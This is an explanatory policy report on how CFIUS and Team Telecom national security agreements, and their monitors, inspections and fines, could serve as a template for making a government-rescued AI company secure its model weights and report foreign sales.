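# CFIUS mitigation agreements as a model for binding a rescued AI company to model-weight security

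## What are CFIUS and Team Telecom agreements, and why consider them for a rescued AI company?

A mitigation agreement is a binding set of conditions that a company accepts to reduce a security risk the US government has found. Two federal committees use these agreements for deals involving foreign investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases of and investments in American businesses. Team Telecom, which the Justice Department chairs, advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on foreign participation in US telecommunications. Either committee can accept a deal it would otherwise oppose if the company agrees to limits on how it runs its business.

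The fullest form is the national security agreement, which the companies and the federal agencies sign. Team Telecom also accepts a letter of agreement, a shorter set of commitments that the FCC makes a condition of a licence. CFIUS has a similar short form, the letter of assurance. A typical agreement names people responsible for security, restricts access to sensitive systems and allows outside inspection of the company.

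American politicians spent much of 2026 arguing over whether the government should own part of the AI industry, and whether it should rescue AI companies that run out of money. Mitigation agreements are relevant here because they show how the government can impose detailed security duties on a private company in exchange for something the company badly wants.

### CFIUS

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975. Its main powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress added in 1988 amid concern about Japanese purchases of defense suppliers and expanded in 2007 and 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) lists nine voting members: the secretaries of the Treasury, State, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy, the attorney general, the US trade representative and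 the director of the White House science office. The secretary of labor and the director of national intelligence are nonvoting members, and the director of national intelligence provides a threat analysis for the committee's reviews.

The committee can review only "covered transactions". These include any merger or purchase that could give a foreigner control of a US business. Since 2018, they have also included some minority investments in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, along with certain land deals near ports and military sites.

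Filing is voluntary for most deals but mandatory for some, such as when a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in one of those sensitive businesses. Companies often file anyway because clearance brings a "safe harbor". According to CFIUS's annual report for 2025, neither the committee nor the president will then reopen the deal, except in specific circumstances such as a material misstatement or a material violation of a mitigation agreement. An unreported deal stays open to review indefinitely.

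CFIUS responds within 30 days to a declaration, which is a short filing. A full notice starts a 45-day review, which can lead to a 45-day investigation and, in extraordinary circumstances, a 15-day extension. If the case then goes to the president, he has 15 days to decide. The process can therefore take 120 days, or longer if the parties withdraw and refile.

A case can end in four ways:

- **Clearance.** CFIUS finds no unresolved security concern and closes the case. In 2025 it cleared 67 percent of covered transactions within the first 30 or 45 days, leaving out the days on which lapses in government funding stopped the clock.
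- **Clearance with conditions.** CFIUS negotiates or imposes mitigation measures and assigns an agency to monitor them. In 2024 it did this for 25 of 209 notices, or 12 percent.
- **Abandonment.** The parties drop the deal. Seven did so in 2024, either because CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or because they refused its terms.
- **Prohibition.** The president blocks the deal or orders the investor to sell. He must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might act to impair national security, and must find that no other law gives adequate protection.

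Presidents have prohibited 11 transactions in all, according to the Congressional Research Service, fewer than half the number that CFIUS put conditions on in 2024 alone. The power to prohibit still gives companies a reason to accept conditions, because the committee may recommend that the president block the transaction if they refuse.

Bargaining can continue even after a president prohibits a deal. In one of the 11 orders, President Biden prohibited Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. President Trump reopened the review and reversed the order, and a national security agreement now gives the US government some rights in U.S. Steel.

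### Team Telecom

Team Telecom worked informally for years before an April 2020 executive order gave it a fixed membership and deadlines. Its members are the attorney general, who chairs it, and the secretaries of defense and homeland security. Other departments advise it.

A company needs the FCC's permission to carry telecommunications traffic between the United States and other countries, or to land an undersea cable in the United States. When an applicant has significant foreign ownership, the FCC generally refers the application to Team Telecom, which has 120 days for an initial review and 90 more for a harder case. The committee can raise no objection, recommend that the FCC grant the licence on condition that the company keeps to a mitigation agreement, or recommend refusal. The FCC makes the decision. Applicants sometimes back down, as they do before CFIUS. After Team Telecom advised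 against a direct cable link to Hong Kong in 2020, Google and Facebook dropped that part of their Pacific cable plan.

The committee can review a licence again years after the FCC has granted it. In 2021 the FCC revoked the authorization of China Telecom's American subsidiary, as the executive branch had recommended the year before. A telecommunications company needs its licence for as long as it operates, so the government keeps its leverage. A company that has closed a CFIUS deal already has most of what it wanted, so the government must rely more on penalties and the threat of reopening the case.

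### Model weights and compute

Model weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up an AI model. A developer that keeps them private runs the model on its servers and sells access to it. Customers send in questions and get answers without receiving the weights. The developer can refuse a customer, watch for misuse or withdraw the model.

Someone who copies the weights escapes all of those controls. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The copy works as well as the original and can run without any connection to the company that trained it.

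A stolen copy of a model's weights cannot be recalled, or made useless the way a stolen password can be by changing it. A court can order a thief to delete the file, but it cannot establish that no other copy exists, and a foreign intelligence service would ignore the order. Even a forced sale, the strongest CFIUS remedy, only reverses a change of ownership and leaves any copied file where it is. Security conditions for weights therefore have to prevent theft.

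Compute is the chips and data-center capacity that developers use to train and run models. It is expensive, and developers often commit to paying for it years ahead, so a company whose revenue disappoints can be left with large fixed bills and idle machines. It could then try to raise money from foreign buyers in three ways. It could sell a copy of the weights outright. It could sell hosting rights, which let a buyer run the model in the buyer's own data centers and usually put a copy of the weights there. Or it could rent out its spare compute, which exposes no weights but may help a foreign customer train a rival model. Financial distress and weak security could therefore arrive together, because a company short of money has reason both to cut security staff and to accept foreign contracts. This argument rests on incentives rather than a documented case.

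### The rescue debate in late 2026

A rescue here means public loans, guarantees or share purchases that keep a failing AI company running. The best-known proposals of 2026 would instead give the government stakes in AI companies to share the industry's profits with the public. White House officials had been discussing one such plan with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year, according to reports collected in June (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). OpenAI would donate shares, and a fund would pass the returns to Americans. A few days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a 50 percent public stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the president as having all but endorsed Sanders's reasoning. By July, Altman was reportedly suggesting that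 each leading AI company give the government 5 percent of its equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). In an interview published on October 1, Trump ruled out nationalizing the AI companies but said of taking shares in them, "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in that company. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. If he is right, a stake is a step toward a rescue, because a government that owns shares loses money when the company fails.

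Opponents want Congress to rule out a rescue before any crisis. On October 29, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, both Democrats, introduced a House resolution to that effect. In it, Casar (2026) argues that insolvent AI firms should go through ordinary bankruptcy, and opposes emergency lending by the Federal Reserve, use of the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund, capital injections and debt guarantees for them. Manríquez (2026) points out in *‘Let Them Fail’* that the first two tools need no new vote of Congress, although a 2010 law bars the Federal Reserve from using its emergency power to save a single failing firm. The resolution is non-binding, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in January. They will be in a stronger position then, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Waters is in line to chair the House Financial Services Committee.

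Opposition to a rescue extends beyond the sponsors of the House resolution against one. The Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) lists the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, among the endorsers. From the right, Bolt (2026), in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, urges Republicans to adopt the same position. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstance. Much of this feeling goes back to the 2008 financial crisis. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that the Obama administration never recovered from the impression that it had saved the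 bankers and held nobody accountable.

Both positions draw on warnings of a bubble. Casar's preamble puts the value of ten or fewer AI-related giants at more than $27 trillion, over 80 percent of US annual output, and describes corporate borrowing for data centers as several times projected revenue. These are an advocate's figures, and the preamble also says the giants are posting record profits. The borrowing is more worrying than the valuation, since it suggests that companies owe money against income they do not yet have. The warnings are also the best argument for a rescue. If a collapse could do as much damage as the 2008 crisis, as the preamble suggests, a future administration will face strong pressure to prevent one, whatever Congress has resolved. Open requests for help are rare. The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter, accuses OpenAI's finance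 chief of urging a federal "backstop" for data-center debt, but Altman wrote in November 2025 that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

As of early December 2026 the government has announced no rescue of an AI company, though some critics already speak of bailouts. Vighi (2026), in *AI's First Bailout*, applies the word to the chipmaker Nvidia, whose shares lost about a trillion dollars in value during the eleven-day absence of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Stanciuc (2026), in *'I can't wait to get back to work'*, reports that the board reinstated him in November and said that input from the US government had left it confident that he posed no national security risk. The government gave Nvidia reassurance about one executive, but did not lend it money or buy its shares. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles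 as an AI Bailout*, call a permitting bill now before the House a "covert" bailout, meaning help through looser rules and other favors. They accept that the bill does not explicitly charge taxpayers for a rescue. The government can write security conditions into a loan contract, but a company that only benefits from a change in the rules has no such contract to sign.

### The proposal under test

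If the government lends to a failing AI company, guarantees its debts or buys its shares, it could make that support conditional on an agreement modeled on a national security agreement. The company would have to protect its model weights to a stated standard and notify the government before selling weights, hosting rights or compute to foreign buyers. People approved by the government would check compliance, and the company would face a penalty for a breach.

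Using such an agreement for a rescued AI company is an inference from the CFIUS and Team Telecom precedents and does not come from a published proposal. Its two parts, government rights inside an American company and a government deal with no foreign buyer, do exist separately. The U.S. Steel agreement gives the government such rights, but it arose from a foreign purchase. The government took its 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel without a foreign buyer. In May 2026 the Commerce Department also agreed to exchange about $2 billion in grants for shares in nine quantum computing companies, as Deutscher notes.

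The idea is worth testing even if a rescue would be unwise. People who would let failing AI companies go bankrupt still need a plan for the weights, because creditors will want the highest price for them. CFIUS could review a foreign purchase of the business, but its powers may not cover a plain licence or a rental of chips. Any rescue might also be arranged over a weekend, as several were in 2008, leaving little time to draft security terms from scratch.

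A CFIUS agreement usually protects an American business from its foreign investor, and the American managers often have little reason to give that investor access to their sensitive systems. But a rescued AI company may have no foreign investor. The agreement would have to guard against outside thieves and the company's own wish to raise cash.

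## What does a national security agreement require of a company?

The law requires CFIUS to keep what companies tell it confidential, even the fact that they filed, and most national security agreements are unpublished. The best independent description of them is *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO read 19 agreements. Seventeen required the company to hire compliance staff who met set criteria, 16 let the government enter and inspect, 11 required particular policies or procedures, and eight required an outside monitor or auditor. GAO warns that these counts cannot be generalized to all the agreements in force, which numbered almost 230 at the end of 2022. Treasury officials told GAO that they tailor each agreement to its deal.

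Team Telecom's letters of agreement are easier to find because they go into the FCC's public files. In October 2021 Consolidated Communications, an American telephone and internet company, signed a letter of 47 numbered paragraphs in exchange for permission to take on more foreign ownership. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, attached the full text to its *Petition to Adopt Conditions to Licenses* (2021), which it filed for Team Telecom. The core terms were still in use in 2025, when the internet provider Metronet agreed to a security officer, staff screening and security plans as part of its deal with T-Mobile, according to Communications Daily's *Metronet Agrees to Take Security Steps as Part of TMobile Deal* (2025).

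### How a risk becomes a set of terms

Before CFIUS can attach conditions to a deal, it must determine that no other law deals adequately with the risk and that the conditions will resolve it. The conditions must also be reasonably calculated to work, and the government must be able to verify and enforce them. A bare promise to take security seriously would not qualify, because no inspector could establish whether the company had kept it.

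On July 29, 2026, CFIUS published the Risk Matrix, a table that sets out this reasoning. It divides a risk into three parts. The threat is a foreign person's intent and capability to harm US national security. The vulnerability is whatever about the American business leaves the country exposed. The consequence is the damage that could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited the vulnerability. The matrix applies these parts to eight categories: critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, information security, personal data security, product integrity, proximity to sensitive sites, supply assurance and technology transfer. Two of these categories are the most relevant to model weights.

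| | Technology transfer | Information security |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A foreign person means to allow unauthorized transfer or use of sensitive technology, and is able to | A foreign person means to reach or exploit sensitive operational or technical data, and is able to |
| Vulnerability | The business owns or develops such technology, including technology with military uses | The business collects and keeps such data |
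| Consequence | Hostile foreigners obtain or use the technology | Hostile foreigners obtain and exploit the data |
| Purpose of the terms | Prevent unauthorized transfer or use, "whether intentional or unintentional" | Prevent unauthorized access and keep the data secure |

Model weights fit both columns because they are a sensitive technology stored as a file of technical data. The words "intentional or unintentional" are broad enough to cover a sale as well as a theft. The threat row fits less well because the foreign person in a CFIUS case is normally the investor, whose record and connections the government can study. Without such an investor, officials would have to assess spies and future customers they could not yet name.

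CFIUS's risk matrix gives a single list of 13 sample measures for all eight risk categories, without showing which measure addresses which risk. The list includes source code reviews, separation of protected technology, outside monitors and a ban on business ties with "foreign actors of concern". That ban matters for foreign sales of weights because it covers a company's commercial dealings as well as its ownership. The list is not binding, and CFIUS reserves the right to propose quite different terms or to recommend that the president prohibit the deal. Gibson Dunn's *Risky Business* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, finds nothing in the matrix that would surprise a specialist. The matrix may be most useful in bargaining, since Simpson Thacher's *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance* (2026) expects buyers and sellers to discuss likely conditions earlier.

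The Trump administration wants simpler agreements. Gibson Dunn reads the matrix as part of an effort to avoid complex, open-ended ones, and Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* suggests that CFIUS may use targeted conditions and letters of assurance more often. CFIUS agreements have generally had no end date, officials told the GAO, although the agencies must periodically review whether each is still needed. An agreement to protect model weights would probably conflict with the administration's preference, because it would have to be long and technical and last for as long as the weights were worth stealing.

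### The people whom the government approves

Since 2019, the Treasury has assigned itself to monitor every new CFIUS agreement, alongside at least one other agency with relevant expertise. People paid by the company do most of the daily supervision. The company usually nominates them, and the government can refuse a nominee.

| Role | Who chooses | Who pays | Reports to | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
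| Security officer | Company nominates, monitoring agencies approve | Company | Management and monitoring agencies | Runs daily compliance |
| Security director | Company nominates, monitoring agencies approve | Company | Board and monitoring agencies | Checks board decisions against the agreement |
| Board observer | Company nominates, monitoring agencies approve | Normally the company | Monitoring agencies | Attends board meetings without a vote |
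| Proxy holder or voting trustee | Depends on the agreement, normally with government approval | Normally the company | Monitoring agencies | Takes the foreign investor's place in governing the business |
| Third-party monitor | Company hires, monitoring agencies may reject | Company | Monitoring agencies | Oversees compliance continuously |
| Third-party auditor | Company hires, monitoring agencies may reject | Company | Monitoring agencies | Examines compliance over a set period |

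One agreement in the GAO sample gave the company 14 days from the effective date to nominate a security officer. The candidate had to be a US citizen with no other nationality, live in the United States, and be eligible for a Secret-level clearance. Treasury officials said the monitoring agencies interview candidates before approving them.

Consolidated's terms were much the same, with 15 days for the nomination and 30 for the government's answer. Its security officer must be available at any hour and meet the agencies in person within 72 hours on request. The company must also give the officer "appropriate senior-level corporate authority", the necessary resources and access to business information. Otherwise, a company could comply by appointing someone too junior to stop anything. AT&T (2019) made a lighter commitment in a letter about an undersea cable, promising only a security contact,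 whom the Department of Homeland Security could reject.

The security director sits on the board, so they should hear of a plan for a foreign licence when the board discusses it, whereas the company might not involve its security officer until the contract was nearly ready. A board observer hears the same discussion and can warn the agencies, but cannot vote. CFIUS also lists a corporate security committee among the arrangements it adopted in 2025.

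Some agreements go further and make the foreign investor completely passive. A proxy holder or voting trustee then represents the investor in running the business. A rescued AI company without a foreign shareholder would not need this clause.

### Divided loyalties

CFIUS expects all the company's designated compliance staff, from security officers to voting trustees, to keep in frequent contact with the monitoring agencies. They must be available to meet the agencies without anyone else from the company present. They may not give the company advice that conflicts with their duties under the agreement, and must report promptly if another position they hold at the company creates a conflict. They must also act in a way that they "reasonably believe is in the national security interest of the United States".

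The security officer is in an awkward position, because the company pays the officer's salary and decides on promotions, yet the officer has to tell the government when the company may have broken the agreement. For example, the security officer of an AI company that is close to running out of cash might learn that a large foreign contract would put the model weights on a poorly protected server. If the officer reported the problem, the company could lose the contract and colleagues could lose their jobs.

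Under the Consolidated letter, the agencies can veto the appointment of a new security officer but not the dismissal of the current one. The company must give notice of a planned departure. After an "unexpected firing" it has five days to tell the agencies, and it may leave the post vacant for up to 60 days. A rescue agreement could require the agencies' non-objection before a dismissal too, so that managers could not remove an inconvenient officer and explain afterwards.

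Directors also face a legal difficulty, because corporate law makes them accountable to shareholders. Verstein (2018), in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, studied how the Pentagon handles this in a program related to CFIUS but separate from it, which covers companies that do secret work and have influential foreign investors or clients. About 400 firms were in the program, with former spies, military officers and law enforcement officials on their boards. The Pentagon asked the firms to waive the duty of loyalty, which normally obliges directors to put the company and its shareholders first.

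Verstein's conclusions are tentative, since the government releases little about the program. He finds its security benefits mixed and its costs high enough that it is often a poor choice. Even so, he raises the possibility of extending it to domestic military contractors and to financial institutions that are too big to fail. A rescued AI company would have something in common with both groups, because it would hold technology with military uses and the government would have decided that it could not let the company collapse.

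### Limits on access

The reach of an agreement depends heavily on how it defines access. In the Consolidated letter, access includes reading, copying or altering data as well as entering a building, and the term "shall be construed broadly to include rather than exclude considered conduct". A narrower definition might not cover an engineer who could copy a file without opening it.

Consolidated must screen new and existing staff through background investigations, checks of criminal records or similar means, and the agencies can object to its screening process. It must also identify each foreign employee to the agencies at least 30 days before giving that person access to customer records, domestic communications or the systems that carry those communications. The agencies then have 30 days to object. The rule is easy to break when a company has many foreign employees. The satellite operator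 Marlink failed to vet at least 186 non-US employees as its own letter required, according to Proskauer's *From Bark to Bite*. At an AI developer, where many researchers are foreign nationals, a similar rule would require frequent notices.

Other terms deal with systems and places. The measures that CFIUS adopted in 2025 included:

- separating computer networks, so that an account on one system does not open another
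- keeping certain facilities, equipment and operations in the United States
- obtaining the government's non-objection before changing where data is stored
- getting approval before foreign nationals visit the business
- restricting communications between the business and its foreign investor

Companies carry out such terms with fairly ordinary tools. *Successful CFIUS Monitorships*, by Cook, Banerji and Klemencic, mentions electronic badges, cameras, closer network monitoring and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in and report what they find. These tools do not depend on who the intruder is, so they would transfer easily to an AI company.

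One agreement in the GAO sample required a security plan to keep a foreign parent company out of protected data. An agreement protecting model weights would have to keep out most of the developer's own staff, because any employee who can copy the weights can also leak them. Keeping operations in the United States would help less. It would stop a customer from hosting a copy abroad, but an intruder can attack an American server from anywhere.

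### Policies, vendors and non-objection

An agreement often leaves the technical detail to plans that the company writes later. Consolidated had 60 days from the FCC's approval to submit a cybersecurity plan and a system security plan, both based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The monitoring agencies then had 60 days to object, so four months could pass before the company had an accepted plan. Its general duty to take "all practicable measures to prevent unauthorized Access" did not depend on the plans, but it is vague. A thief could copy a terabyte of weights in far less than four months, so a government lender would be wise to approve the security plan before paying out the loan.

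Outsiders can also gain access through suppliers and contractors. Consolidated had 30 days to list its core network equipment by manufacturer and model, and every firm that installed, operated or repaired it. A separate list covered outsourced and overseas services, with the approximate number of foreigners who would have access and their roles, citizenship and work locations. The company must update this information every quarter. It must also give 30 days' notice before introducing a new make or model of equipment or a new service provider, and the agencies may object. An AI company would need similar terms for the firms that run its data centers.

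Non-objection lets the company proceed without the agencies signing off on every change, but it puts pressure on them to respond in time. The Consolidated letter gives them 30 or 60 days, depending on the subject, and makes it a breach for the company to ignore a "timely" objection. The word "timely" suggests that a late objection would have less force, or none.

The letter has a stricter rule for disclosures to foreigners. Consolidated needs the Justice Department's written consent or a US court's permission before it gives any foreign government, company or person access to customer records, domestic communications or network systems. If the department does not answer, the company has to wait. The rule does not cover the employees and contractors whom the agencies review separately. For a sale of model weights to a foreign buyer, requiring written consent would be safer than requiring only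 notice, because officials might read the notice too late.

### Incident reports and inspections

Consolidated must report a security incident within 48 hours of learning information that reasonably indicates one. The broad definition of an incident includes suspected breaches of the letter, newly found weaknesses that intruders have introduced through a supplier, and failed break-ins that could affect the company's ability to comply. If the agencies ask for a fuller account, the company has 15 days to supply it, and it must fix the problem to their satisfaction.

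Contractors have 48 hours to tell Consolidated about a data breach, and Consolidated then has 48 hours to tell the government. The government could therefore learn of a breach four days after a contractor discovers it. That delay may be tolerable for billing records, some of which a company can change, but the useful time to respond to a theft of model weights is while the thief is still copying them.

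The company must also submit an annual report covering incidents, foreign-made equipment, owners with 5 percent or more, updated security plans and any foreseeable event that would trigger a duty under the letter. If it had nothing to notify during the year, it must certify that, which makes it harder to pass off a failure to report as a year without incidents.

The agencies can check these reports by inspecting the company. Consolidated agreed to allow site visits, hand over documents and "approve all requests to conduct on-site interviews of Consolidated employees". In CFIUS cases, according to the GAO, the agencies plan a visit with the company and draw up an agenda. They may then inspect buildings, review records and systems, and interview staff below management level. They often bring their own specialists, such as Navy engineers or Army chemists. Afterwards they can require changes,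 and they once told a company to update a policy and its staff training.

A visit with an agreed agenda is good for finding weak procedures but less suited to catching managers who are hiding something. Interviews with junior staff partly make up for that. To inspect an AI developer, the agencies would need people who understand how its engineers store, move and run the weights.

### Outside monitors and auditors

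Of the eight agreements in the GAO sample that required outside help, one called for an initial audit and let the agencies demand another every year. Another required the company to replace certain software, and a monitor made on-site reviews during the replacement. The company hires and pays the outside firm, but the agencies can reject its choice and comment on the plan of work.

According to *Third Party Monitors in CFIUS National Security Mitigation Agreements* (Cook, Levesque and Shahid, 2021), monitors test each safeguard once, or on a weekly, monthly, quarterly or annual schedule. They may review source code, examine software meant to stop data leaks, or search employees' messages for forbidden transfers. All three authors work for Ankura, a firm that provides monitors, so they have an interest in recommending monitors.

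A monitor is supposed to represent the agencies inside the company, but Cook and colleagues add that it can sometimes argue to the agencies for the outcome the company prefers. The company pays for both services, so a monitor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to please it. CFIUS has responded with terms that require monitors, auditors, security officers and security directors to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest.

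Cook and colleagues consider a monitor especially useful when a single theft could do irreparable harm, or when the company has an immature security program or is reorganizing. A failing AI developer could well meet all three conditions. But making the company pay for its monitor saves the public less after a rescue, because some of the money would come from the government's loan.

### Sales, bankruptcy and new terms

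An agreement also has to remain effective when the business changes. CFIUS may require foreign investors to get its approval before they increase their stakes, and may reserve rights for the government in case the company abandons a line of business. Consolidated must give 30 days' notice before it changes its ownership, structure or business model. The letter gives the agencies an express right to object if the company offers a new service, but not if it changes owners.

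Its bankruptcy provision is even weaker. Consolidated has up to 30 days after starting a proceeding to notify the agencies, so they could learn of it after the creditors do. That was reasonable for a company that nobody expected to fail. A rescued AI company would need to warn the government much earlier, for instance when its cash fell below a set level.

The strongest clause in the letter covers how its terms can be revised. If the monitoring agencies (CMAs) find the terms inadequate, Consolidated must resolve their concerns, "according deference to the CMAs' views on the need for modification." The company may reject a particular change, but the agencies can ask the FCC to modify or revoke its licenses if the concern remains, or if the company breaches the terms. A similar clause would suit AI security, where an adequate defense can become obsolete within months. But a lender has no license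 to revoke, so a rescue agreement would need another penalty that would deter the company as strongly.

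## How well are these agreements monitored, and what does a breach cost?

For most of its history, CFIUS almost never punished companies for breaking agreements. It issued only two fines between its creation in 1975 and the end of 2022, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement*. It then published seven more in two years, including one of $60 million, and raised the maximum fine. But CFIUS has disclosed no fines for 2025, when its agencies made about half as many inspections as in 2024. A company considering a breach would weigh both the size of the fine and the chance of being caught.

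### The maximum fine

Many descriptions of CFIUS still give the maximum fine as $250,000 or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. That limit now applies only to older agreements. The Treasury set a higher one in a rule that it published in the Federal Register (2024) in November of that year. For an agreement, condition or order made on or after December 26, 2024, CFIUS may fine anyone who violates a material provision up to the greatest of four amounts:

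- $5 million
- the value of the violator's interest in the US business at the time of the transaction
- the value of that interest at the time of the violation, or as close to it as anyone can practicably measure
- the value of the transaction filed with CFIUS

The limit applies to each violation separately. Suppose a foreign investor pays $20 million for a stake in a young AI company, and the stake is worth $500 million when the investor breaks the agreement. CFIUS could fine the investor up to $500 million under the new rule, compared with $20 million under the old one. If the stake had lost value instead, the limit would still be $20 million.

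These measures suit an investor better than the American business. A company does not own a stake in itself, so its maximum penalty would probably be the value of the filed transaction. A rescue without a foreign investor might not involve a CFIUS filing, in which case the rescue contract would have to specify its own penalty amount.

The new limit also covers few of the agreements now in force. CFIUS was monitoring 242 agreements and conditions at the end of 2024 and terminated 23 during 2025, so at least 219 of the 234 that remained dated from before 2025. Nearly all of those keep the old limit. For agreements made before October 11, 2018, CFIUS must also show that the violator acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

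In the Federal Register notice, the Treasury said that the law sets no maximum and that the $250,000 figure had not changed in more than 15 years. It added that some transactions are too small for their value to be an adequate limit on the fine. One critic of the change argued that most breaches come from human error or misunderstanding the terms. The Treasury replied that a violation need not lead to a fine and that CFIUS would continue to weigh the circumstances. Two other commenters wanted a maximum above $5 million.

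The rule also raised the penalty for misleading CFIUS. In 2024 a foreign buyer's filing contained five material misstatements, including forged documents and signatures. CFIUS rejected the filing and imposed the maximum penalty then available, $250,000 for each misstatement, for a total of $1.25 million. The same misstatements could now bring $25 million in penalties.

CFIUS begins the penalty process with a notice that explains the violation and the proposed fine. The company has 20 business days to ask for reconsideration, and the committee has another 20 to decide. Either period can be extended, and the two sides can settle at any time before the final decision. CFIUS's *Enforcement and Penalty Guidelines* still give the earlier 15-day periods, but the regulation prevails where the two conflict.

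Under those guidelines, officials consider the harm to national security, whether the violator acted deliberately or hid the facts, how long the violation lasted, and the seniority of the people who knew about it. Promptly admitting the violation and thoroughly fixing it count in the company's favor. Officials also consider whether the security officer had enough authority, access and independence, so a company that appoints an officer without them risks a larger fine for a breach.

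### Remedies other than a fine

CFIUS can reopen its review of the deal, which removes the safe harbor and may lead to new conditions. The president could ultimately order the investor to sell. Investors have most reason to fear this remedy, but GAO notes that CFIUS can reopen a review over a breach only if it finds no other appropriate way to enforce the agreement. CFIUS does not describe any of its nine published penalty cases as ending in a reopened review.

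CFIUS can take the milder course of negotiating a remediation plan, in which the company promises to repair the failure and prevent another. Under the regulation for land deals, reproduced in FindLaw's *Effect of lack of compliance*, CFIUS can treat a failure to follow the plan as a material breach of the original agreement. The Treasury cites a matching regulation for investments in businesses.

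CFIUS can also require the company to file its future covered transactions for up to five years, whereas most investors can choose whether to file. This requirement would burden a foreign fund that buys many American businesses, but would have little effect on a company that expects no more foreign deals.

Finally, CFIUS can seek an injunction, a court order that requires or forbids an action. It would be the most useful of these remedies against a planned sale of model weights, because a judge could stop the transfer before it happened. It would be much less useful after a theft. But the government would have to learn of the sale in time, which depends on the company's notices and the agencies' inspections.

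### The published fines

The table shows every fine on the public list that CFIUS maintains.

| Year | Fine | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60 million | T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly |
| 2024 | $18 million | The parties to a purchase failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary |
| 2024 | $8.5 million | Majority shareholders removed all the independent directors, leaving nobody in the security director's post |
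| 2024 | $1.25 million | A party made false statements in a filing, with forged documents |
| 2023 | $990,000 | A company twice failed to keep a notice of its foreign ownership on its website |
| 2023 | $200,000 | A party missed the deadline for the foreign buyer to sell its interest |
| 2023 | $100,000 | A smaller party missed the same kind of deadline |
| 2019 | $750,000 | A party failed to restrict and monitor access to protected data under an interim order |
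| 2018 | $1 million | A party repeatedly breached its agreement, lacked required security policies and sent inadequate reports |

The public list of fines is incomplete. Debevoise's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report in Context* (2025), a law firm's commentary, counts five fines in 2024, four of them for breaking mitigation terms, but only three of those four appear as separate entries on the list. The nine published fines total about $91 million, and T-Mobile's accounts for two-thirds of that.

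T-Mobile signed its national security agreement in 2018 because the company formed by its merger with Sprint would have foreign owners. CFIUS found that T-Mobile violated the agreement between August 2020 and June 2021, and that the violations harmed national security. T-Mobile's late reports delayed CFIUS's attempts to investigate and limit the damage. CFIUS issued a penalty notice in 2023 and resolved the case in 2024, roughly three years after the violations ended.

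The fine was large by CFIUS's standards but less than a quarter of one percent of the deal's value, which the companies had put at about $26 billion when they announced it. The old rule would have allowed a far larger fine, so the committee's own judgment, rather than the legal maximum, limited the amount.

T-Mobile is also the only company that CFIUS names on the list, and it had already publicly disclosed its agreement. Confidentiality keeps the others anonymous. An anonymous fine costs a company money but does little damage to its reputation with customers and investors. For a large technology company, that damage could hurt more than the fine.

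In the $18 million case, the agreement allowed a foreign company to buy some assets from an American business as long as the most sensitive ones went into a protected subsidiary. The parties closed the deal without properly transferring those assets, so the foreign buyer could have gained access to them. As part of the settlement, the buyer agreed to give up its interest in the subsidiary. CFIUS may waive portions of the fine if the parties complete the sale and the other corrective steps. The forced sale may have been the heavier penalty, although CFIUS has not published the subsidiary's value.

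An agreement about model weights could plausibly fail because the company promises to move its weights to a more secure network, receives its money and then falls behind on the move. Officials told GAO that violations tend to occur in the first phase of an agreement, while the company is still setting up its policies.

The $8.5 million case began when a company's majority shareholders, in a struggle for control, organized the removal of all its independent directors. This left the security director's seat vacant and ended the board's government security committee, removing the people who were supposed to check compliance. The settlement also resolved an investigation into whether the company had passed intellectual property to outsiders. The case supports giving the government a say over dismissals as well as appointments.

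The smaller fines do not closely match the danger of the breach. One company paid $990,000 over a missing website notice, while two parties that let foreign ownership continue past a deadline paid $200,000 and $100,000. CFIUS gives reasons for the difference. In the website case, managers were involved, the violations went on for some time, and the company did not report them and had no compliance training. In the other two cases, the pandemic had made it hard to find buyers, and the party that paid $100,000 was small and unsophisticated. But both parties had gone a long time without seriously trying to sell, and had repeatedly broken other terms.

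The two oldest cases resemble the failures that would worry a government lender to an AI company. According to GAO, the 2018 fine concerned a company that had not set up the security policies required by its two-year-old agreement. The 2019 fine came a year after the order it enforced. CFIUS acted faster in both cases than it did with T-Mobile, but the fines were at most $1 million.

### Violations that brought no fine

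Many violations end with a letter rather than a penalty. The monitoring agencies may send a "Determination of Noncompliance Transmittal", which records that a violation occurred. They use it when they decide to take no further action, or when they need more information before deciding on a penalty. If the company commits another violation, CFIUS can count the letter against it.

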